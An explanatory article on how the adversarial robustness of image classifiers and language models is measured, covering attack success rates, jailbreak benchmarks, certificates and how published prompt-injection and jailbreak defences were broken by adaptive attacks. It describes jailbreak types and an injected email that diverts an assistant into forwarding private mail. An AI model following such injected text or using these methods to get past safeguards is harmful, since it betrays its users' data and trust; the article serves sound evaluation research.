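# Measuring and Reporting the Adversarial Robustness of AI Models

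## What is adversarial robustness and how is it tested?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A model that fails on one input in a thousand may be reliable enough for everyday users, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly. Researchers studied the problem for years in image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the test's judge marks as achieved.

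### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model makes an error, often by a change too slight for a person to notice. Altered images are the oldest of the well-known cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, cites altered images that caused classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs. Failure is easy to recognise in these cases because the classifier's label differs from the correct one.

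A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests such as those for help with violent crime. One common type sets the request inside a role-play, so that the model answers as a character to whom the usual rules do not apply. Other types encode the request or translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

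In a prompt injection, someone other than the user usually hides instructions in material the model will read, to divert it from the user's task. Suppose an AI assistant sorts someone's email, and a stranger sends a message containing text aimed at the assistant. If the attack works, the assistant forwards private mail to the stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and attribute the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel.

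A robustness test needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and budget, because no test can cover attackers in general. Calling a model "robust" means little without one. The budget might be a number of attempts, an amount of computing or some hours of a specialist's time. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system. The black-box case is closer to what most outsiders can do, while testers use the white-box case to see how a system holds up against the strongest attacker.

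### A language-model test, step by step

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it documents every stage. It tested eight open-weight models, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone can download. MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

Testers first choose harmful goals, which are specific things an attacker wants from the model. The MLCommons team used 264 goals, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crimes, privacy and hate. To select them, the team ran about 12,000 existing test prompts on twelve models. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models and ranked them by how many models answered safely. Two people then picked the final 24 per category from the top 75.

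The next step is to turn the goals into inputs. A person can improvise them, a program can search for ones that work (often with one language model writing attempts and another scoring them), or testers can apply a fixed list of known techniques. MLCommons used a fixed list of twelve published types of jailbreak, eleven of which count in the results. Its threat model is a black-box attacker who sends one message and gets one reply.

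The testers then send the inputs to the model and store the responses. The MLCommons team also sent every goal in its plain form to learn how each model responds without an attack.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides from each response whether the attack succeeded. The simplest judges are rules that look for refusal phrases. MLCommons used a group of language models, which its team checked against human markings. The models score each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on whether it gives real help towards that behaviour. Rules for each category then convert the two scores into a verdict.

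What remains is a division. If the test has 100 goals and the judge marks 12 as achieved, then

ASR = 12 / 100 = 12%.

Many tests allow several attempts per goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works. The share of goals achieved this way is usually called ASR@N, where N is the number of attempts. Suppose the attacker makes ten attempts at each of the 100 goals, and the judge marks 30 of the 1,000 responses as harmful, spread across 12 goals. ASR@10 is 12%, but only 3% of the responses were harmful. Either figure could be reported as the success rate, so a reader who sees only "a success rate of 12%" cannot tell whether it is a share of goals or of responses.

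The 12% figure also doesn't measure how much the attack contributed. Across all models and attacks, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 18.65% of the attack prompts and 11.08% of the plain ones. They call the difference, about 7.6 percentage points, the "Resilience Gap". Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those models might be robust, or they might have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

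### What the 12% depends on

At least five choices sit behind a figure like this: the goals, the attacker, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the judge.

The choice of goals affects the results, since some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. The MLCommons team deliberately chose goals on which most models behave safely and a few do not, which suits a test of whether attacks make models less safe. Because of this selection, the 11.08% figure doesn't estimate how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

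An attack's success rate can depend on its settings as well as on the technique. Most jailbreak methods have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds or worked examples. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that the rate varies so much across them that a result for one setting reveals little about the method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking that reversed when the settings changed. On one model, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat an attack built on a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. The researchers then cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one and allowed the fictional-scenario attack five answers per goal instead of one. With these settings, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

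Attempts follow simple arithmetic, at least in the idealised case. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, even though the attack and the model stay the same. Real attacks depart from this calculation because goals differ in difficulty and a good attacker learns from each failure.

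More attempts help an attacker only if the model's answers vary. The most important setting for this is temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. In their baseline run, neither a simple keyword rule nor a stricter judge counted any successes. They then asked for 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. This time the keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes, and the stricter judge counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so even the lower figure should be treated with caution, but a single refusal did not show that the model would refuse the same request again.

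The judge can matter more than everything else together. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase. The stricter judge, a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, put the rate at 2.7%. Part of the explanation is almost comic: on one model, 31 of the 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal and no help either. (The 2.7% is not the true value. The authors did not check that judge against human markings, and they tested only three small models.)

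The field has no agreed definition of a successful attack. Some studies count any response that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason why they could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks they tested. Researchers testing agents also have to decide whether an attack succeeds if it distracts the assistant from its user's task but does not achieve the attacker's goal, such as getting mail forwarded.

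### The vocabulary of measurement

Other fields have long dealt with numbers that depend on the method used to obtain them. One is metrology, the science of measurement, which takes its standard definitions from the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012).

Metrologists first ask for the *measurand*, the quantity one intends to measure. Steel expands when it warms, so "the length of this steel rod" needs a temperature to be a full description. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C, even a perfect reading is wrong until it is corrected. In an attack test, the threat model and the definition of success complete the definition of the measurand in the same way that the temperature does for the rod. Statisticians call the underlying quantity that a measured figure should estimate the *estimand*.

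Error is the difference between a measured value and a reference value, and it has two parts. *Systematic error* stays the same or changes predictably across repeated measurements, and an estimate of it is called a *bias*. *Random error* varies unpredictably. For example, a language model that chooses its words partly by chance might yield 12 successes on one run and 15 on another. Averaging over more runs reduces random error, but it does not remove systematic error, such as the tendency to mark safe responses as unsafe that Maple and colleagues found in their own judges.

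*Uncertainty* is a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably assign to the measurand, such as the half-width of an interval. A result normally consists of a value and its uncertainty. JCGM also defines a component called *definitional uncertainty*, which comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. If the definition of the rod's length doesn't specify a temperature, a range of lengths fits it, and a better instrument will not narrow that range. An ASR reported without the number of attempts has much larger definitional uncertainty for the same reason.

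*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a measurement with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when the people, place and equipment differ. A laboratory's results can be highly repeatable and still differ from every other laboratory's, for example because it always uses the same lenient judge.

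It is not obvious how far these ideas carry over, because a model's robustness, unlike a rod's length, depends on an opponent. Two competent people who measure a rod more carefully should get closer answers, but two teams who attack a model more carefully may get answers that are further apart, because one may find a method that the other misses. A model's measured robustness can also drop overnight when somebody publishes a new attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current tests may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do, and that a result holds for a particular moment.

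One response is to draw on psychometrics, the testing of mental traits and abilities. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measuring AI behaviour may have more in common with psychometrics than with metrology, which may suit physical signals from hardware. The comparison is helpful but loose, since examiners do not normally search for the one question that a candidate will get wrong. Another response is to agree on a list of attacks and use it in every test. This gives a much better-defined quantity, but it describes the model's behaviour only against that list, and real attackers can use other methods.

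### Who wants a single figure

Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws, used to produce mainly descriptions of what went wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards numerical results, which people now use to claim that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard has worked.

Maple and colleagues name three uses for jailbreak benchmarks: procurement, decisions on whether to release a model, and reports to regulators. Each has different requirements. A company choosing between two email assistants needs a fair ranking. If one vendor reports an attack success rate of 12% and the other 18%, but the first allowed one attempt per goal and the second allowed fifty, the product with the higher rate may well be safer. A developer deciding whether a model is ready needs to know whether a drop from 12%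 to 9% after new safety training could be due to chance. A regulator who sets a limit needs a given rate to mean the same thing at every company, and needs some idea of how the rate in a test relates to harm outside it.

Current practice falls short of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current approaches to measuring AI risk as generally lacking in standardisation, repeatability and precision. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's centre for AI standards, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured. Better habits might close the gap, but a property that depends on an opponent's skill may not be reducible to one number, however careful the tester. It is still unclear whether an attack success rate, or any other figure, can be a well-defined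 quantity with a stated uncertainty.

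## When is robustness a well-defined quantity?

Image classifiers are the easiest place to start, because researchers can state exactly which changes an attacker may make to a picture. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the usual threat model, the attacker may change every pixel but can't move any colour value by more than 8/255, which is eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. Changes of that size are usually hard to see.

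*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ a change to the image. The image counts as a success only if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the limit. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, because leaving the picture alone is one of the allowed changes. The size needs a definition too. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest change to any single colour value, as in the CIFAR-10 example. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

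This definition doesn't involve an attacker, so once the classifier, the images, the norm and ε are fixed, there is one correct answer, whoever does the measuring. That answer is hard to compute. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours, too many to check one by one. Some methods find the exact answer using logic or optimisation, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that none had scaled beyond moderate-sized networks.

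### Bounds from attacks and certificates

Researchers can bound the true value from above and below. An attack searches for an allowed change to an image that produces a wrong label. If it succeeds, the image is not robust. If it fails, a better attack might succeed, so the share of images still labeled correctly after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A *certificate* is a proof, sometimes with a stated confidence, that no allowed change to an input alters the output. A correctly classified image with a certificate counts as a success. An image may still be robust if the proof method fails, because most methods are conservative. The share of images with both a correct label and a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

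Suppose attacks break 45% of the test images, including those the classifier gets wrong anyway, and certificates prove the classifier robust on another 40%. The remaining 15% are undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't reflect sampling error, so testing ten times as many images would leave it about as wide. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow it.

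Now suppose a second classifier has bounds of 48% and 50%. Someone who ran only the attacks would prefer the first classifier, by 55% to 50%, although its true robust accuracy could be as low as 40%. Mu and Lim warn that a ranking based on attacks may differ from the ranking by actual robustness. They add that the gap between the two bounds is often substantial in practice.

The gap between provable and measured robustness can also be very small. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, lists a small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64% under the leaderboard's standard attacks. The difference is 40 images in a test set of 10,000, so the network's robustness is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 93% for the models at the top of the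 leaderboard.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* produces certificates for much larger networks. It does so by wrapping an existing classifier in a new one, which Cohen and colleagues call the smoothed classifier. For each image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Run the original classifier on the copies and count the labels. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that noisy copies are most likely to get.
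3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is one half or less, abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.99 it gives about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1.0 can move one value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about eight of 255 steps each.

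The formula works because when an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so the winning label cannot lose all of its support at once. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary between labels, at right angles to the attacker's shift. If 99% of the cloud lies on the correct side of that boundary, the cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations from it. The attacker then has to move the centre by 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16, before the label's share drops to half.

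Nobody can observe the true probability for a neural network, so p must be a confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to calculate the bound, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. For p to reach 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must get the same label. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all *n* copies agree, the bound is only 0.001^(1/*n*). With σ = 0.5, full agreement among 100 copies certifies a radius of about 0.75, and full agreement among 100,000 certifies about 1.9.

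Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifier that reached 12% got only 44% of unaltered pictures right, because the heavy noise that allows a large radius also makes pictures harder to recognise.

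The guarantee applies only inside the ℓ2 radius. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes every one by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, so a certificate of radius 1.16 does not cover everything the leaderboard's threat model allows. It also does not cover a sticker on a stop sign, unless the ℓ2 size of that change is very small. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, along with several negative results about the method.

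*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites a "Shadow Attack" against certified classifiers. Such an attack does not refute the mathematics behind the certificate, because it uses changes that are outside the certified region but that a person may still overlook.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. A classifier can be certified to keep labeling a cat as a dog, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers. Finally, an attacker who cannot force a wrong answer may still be able to make the smoothed classifier abstain, which could be harmful if the classifier is used in a car.

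### Why attack results were too optimistic

Most published robustness figures are based on attacks, with no certificate. Such figures can overstate robustness but cannot understate it, and for years they overstated it by a wide margin.

The standard attacks on classifiers use gradients, which show how the model's error responds to a slight change in each pixel. An attacker can follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. Some defences make the gradient less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack fails even though the model is still vulnerable. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes. A defence can include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient changes from one query to the next, or pass the input through so many rounds of computation that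 the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They developed an attack technique for each of the three kinds of masking and used these techniques to get around such defences.

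Testers therefore need an *adaptive attack*, one designed or adjusted against the particular defence. Researchers began using adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from the major conferences, whose developers had all tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a problem for anyone who wants a standard measurement.

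AutoAttack was an attempt to automate as much of the evaluation as possible. It runs four attacks in turn, with no settings to adjust, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *RobustBench*, the 2020 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that introduced the leaderboard, notes that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures earlier papers had reported.

RobustBench gets reliable results partly by accepting only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation procedure for each input. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard's organisers concede that adaptive tests "cannot be standardized by definition", but welcome them as a supplement. They therefore rank each model by its best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any credible attack.

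Several entries show why the supplement is needed. One model had the highest score on the list under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its unusual design lowered that to 73.10%, which put it second. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used adversarial images made on a related model. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The standard attack is therefore good, but its estimate is not always close to the true value, and the size of the error depends on the defence.

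Even the choice of software can affect measured robustness. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, giving each the same limit on queries to the model. It scored each implementation on how close it came to the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. A score of 100% means the implementation always matched the best attack, and 0% means it found nothing in the relevant range. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in a popular software library. The library's version restarted the search five times by default instead of once, so it used up its queries before trying smaller changes.

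Cinà and colleagues also checked for broken attacks. If the attacker may change a picture without limit, every attack should succeed on every picture. One implementation succeeded only 38% of the time on CIFAR-10, which shows a fault in the attack rather than robustness in the models. No implementation scored 100%, so a tester who relies on one attack probably overstates robustness at least slightly.

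### Where the image leaderboard stands

In April 2026 the best model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The 2018 method that popularized training on adversarial examples has 44.04% on the same list. The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Progress on the list has slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024. It also found that their accuracy on unaltered pictures is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or similar architecture.

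Better training could close only part of the gap between current robust accuracy and 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes, extrapolated from the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would also score only about 90%, because some of the changes within the 8/255 limit had altered what the picture appeared to show. If a picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse, a classifier that stops calling it one has not failed, but robust accuracy counts this as a failure. The human study was small, so the 90% estimate for people is rough. Still, the result shows that robust accuracy, though exactly defined, differs from what people meant by robustness.

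The choice of allowed input changes also affects measured robustness more than most differences between models do. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when it takes the worst case over several norms. A classifier with a respectable ℓ∞ score may do much worse against an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels. A robust accuracy of 70% therefore means little without the norm and ε.

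### Language models have no agreed set of changes

For language models, researchers cannot even specify these details. The number of altered words is a poor measure of the size of a change, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who wants help with a crime also has no reason to stay close to any original wording.

A tester could still impose a limit, for example on how many words the attacker may add, and try to prove robustness within it. Such a limit gives a well-defined quantity, but real attackers would ignore it. If the tester instead allows every possible text, one successful text per goal is enough to count the goal as lost. General-purpose models might then all score close to zero, which would make the measure of little use for choosing between them.

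Most tests therefore establish no lower bound on a model's robustness. They measure how the model fared against certain attackers, which gives only an upper bound, and the history of image classifiers suggests that such bounds are often far too high.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was happening with twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations found attack success rates near zero, but they generally used fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack programs with little computing power. The team instead chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

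They used four kinds of attacker. One followed gradients, as in the image work. One was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. One was an evolutionary search, in which a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. The last was a group of more than 500 people in a public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

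| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks off untrusted text or repeats the user's task | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
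| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret the attacker does not know | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the run with a hidden second run | Search, with full knowledge of the defence | 95% |

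Attacks from fixed lists had succeeded far less often. On a standard set of prompt injections, attack success rates were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The assumption about what the attacker knows can also change the result considerably. Against MELON, the same kind of search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

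Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers in the table. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the goals and the criteria for success differ. They also set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, and did not measure how much effort it took. A defence that takes an attacker a day of computing to break may be worth having, even if it ends up at 96% in a table like this.

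The competition gives reason to doubt even these upper bounds. On a selected subset of challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Hundreds of people competing for cash are not directly comparable with one program, but their success shows that 69% underestimates what an attacker could do.

Li, Han and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). People attacking over several turns of conversation had success rates above 70% against defences with reported rates in single digits for automated, single-message attacks. Because both the type of attacker and the number of turns changed, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from human skill and how much from the extra turns.

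Work in 2026 has mostly reinforced the point. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it and let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The filter may have succeeded partly because its job was much better defined than the model's, since "this secret must not appear" is easier to specify than "do not be manipulated". However, it was tested against only one attacker, and another might still get past it.

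Detectors have done no better when the attacker knows about them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attacks optimised against both the model and its detector cut the share of jailbreaks detected to near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks got past all eight prompt-injection defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

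More developers now describe their tests as adaptive, but these tests vary widely. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence from November, reports strong results against "adaptive adversaries" that add standard injection patterns to existing jailbreaks or repeatedly substitute synonyms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), from the same month, describes a more demanding test for web-browsing agents, in which the attacker refines its attack separately against each defence and can use the defence's own explanations as feedback. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had also passed adaptive tests of some sort, so the label alone is weak evidence.

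### Fixing a distribution instead

If a tester cannot determine the worst case, that is, whether any allowed input causes a failure, they can define an easier quantity called *probabilistic robustness*. They specify a probability distribution over inputs and ask how often an input drawn from it causes a failure. For an image, the distribution might be uniform over all neighbours within ε, and the classifier passes if it mislabels less than a set fraction of them.

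This is much easier to estimate, because ordinary sampling works. If a tester draws *n* independent inputs and sees no failures, then with confidence 1 − α the failure probability is at most

1 − α^(1/*n*).

If none of 3,000 draws fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. When some draws fail, exact binomial methods give the same kind of bound. Randomised smoothing uses the same statistical step to find p.

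Mu and Lim object that this approach requires somebody to choose a tolerance, often with no good reason for one value over another. They also object that no finite sample can show for certain that the true share is below the tolerance, so the tester has to add a second parameter for the confidence. The result is a probability about a probability, which they think few readers will interpret correctly.

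The same method can certify a language model statistically. A tester writes a program that picks a harmful goal at random from a list, picks a type of jailbreak and varies the wording. The tester runs 3,000 of these inputs through the model at a stated temperature, and a judge marks each response as harmful or not. If the judge marks none as harmful, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs from this program get a harmful response, provided that the judge is right. Another laboratory with the same program, model and judge would be estimating the same quantity, which makes this a much better measurement by the standards of metrology than a report that testers tried to break the model and failed.

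The obvious objection is that attackers search for inputs that work instead of drawing them from the tester's program, and these inputs may be so rare that sampling never finds one. If only one in 10^100 of the picture's 10^200 neighbours is adversarial, no feasible sample will contain one, yet 10^100 of them exist and a gradient might lead to one. The prompt-injection results show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 1% attack success rate may have accurately described how Spotlighting handled the standard list, but it gave almost no indication of how Spotlighting would handle the search, which succeeded more than 95% of the time.

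The objection does not apply to randomised smoothing, because a theorem connects performance under random noise to the worst case. If the classifier gives the same answer on enough noisy copies of an input, no attacker can change the smoothed answer (the most common answer across noisy copies) by altering the input within a given radius. A comparable theorem for text would need a defined set of allowed edits, but jailbreaks are not limited to any such set.

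Defenders of the statistical approach have two replies. The first is that many attackers don't search for new jailbreaks. They copy one from the internet and try it once or twice, so a distribution over known jailbreaks is a reasonable model of their behavior, at least until the list goes out of date. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument when they call detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

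The other reply is to include the attacker's search in the distribution. An automated attacker is a program with a budget and some randomness, so a tester can treat one complete run against a randomly chosen goal as a single draw. Attempts within a run depend on each other because the attacker learns from its failures, but separate runs can be independent if the attacker starts afresh each time. The tester can then put a confidence bound on the probability that this attacker, with this budget, achieves a goal, and the bound fully accounts for that program's adaptation.

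It does not cover a better program or a person with a new idea. Human attackers are also hard to treat as random draws, because they talk to each other, improve with practice and choose which challenges to enter. A tester could recruit people at random from some pool and give each the same number of hours, but the result would describe only that pool, which may not include the most skilled attackers.

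## What does an attack success rate estimate?

A tester who fixes the goals, the attacker and the budget defines a success rate that can be estimated by sampling. Most published success rates lack such a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues explain what a definition must contain and when comparing two rates makes sense.

Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who expects future patients to do better on the new treatment is making an inference from the trial to a wider population. A doctor who calls the new treatment superior is also making a value judgement, because side effects and cost may matter too. Both doctors are comparing the treatments' survival rates in that wider population. Those rates are the estimands,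 and the trial's figures are estimates of them.

If the 65% were alive after two years and the 40% after three, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid, because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues think no reasonable medical study would contain this mistake, but they often find it in comparisons of attack success rates.

### The parts of a definition

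Their remedy is a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- The *success criterion* settles, for any request and response, whether the response counts as harmful. It is an ideal, like the ruling of an expert who knows the company's policy perfectly.
- The *goal distribution* is the population of harmful requests that the tester wants to draw conclusions about.
- The *conditions* cover everything else about the attack, including the attacker's method, knowledge and resources.

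The tester must also say how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per goal. Once all of this is fixed, an attacker working under these conditions has a definite probability of achieving a goal drawn at random from the distribution. An attack success rate estimates this probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the *attack success probability*. In the actual test, the tester uses a fallible judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution.

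Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the quantities the rates are meant to estimate would bear on the claim being made. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate is a sound estimate of the quantity it is meant to estimate. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's violates this condition, as does a list of "harmful" requests that are mostly harmless.

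A definition of a harmful response must be relevant to safety as well as precise. A tester could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", and the resulting rate would be exact and repeatable, but it would not measure harm.

The goal distribution is the hardest part to specify. Medical researchers can describe the patients who have a disease, but nobody has a list of the requests that attackers will make. Testers usually settle for requests similar to the ones they test. The estimand depends on the attacker as well as the model.

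### Best of 392 against one

The main case study is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model. Their own attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It had a success rate of 0.89. An established attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had a success rate of 0.31.

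Huang and colleagues got the 0.89 by generating eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model chose the most promising one, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. They got the 0.31 by running the search for 500 steps and judging a single response to the final version of the request. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and 0.31 is the share for which one response is. If a request has only a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response each time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

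The newer attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives the older attack 392 chances, using the versions of the request its search produced along the way.

They then looked for the source of the newer attack's advantage. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 increased with temperature. So across most of the range, a higher temperature made success less likely on many requests and gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded.

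The success rate over repeated attempts depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The share that succeed at least once is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request instead has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, that share rises from an expected 20% with one attempt to above 99.99% with 49.

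Unequal numbers of attempts also distort baselines. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, but they sent each plain request, with no jailbreak, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that study's 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% on this model, and most were below 60%.

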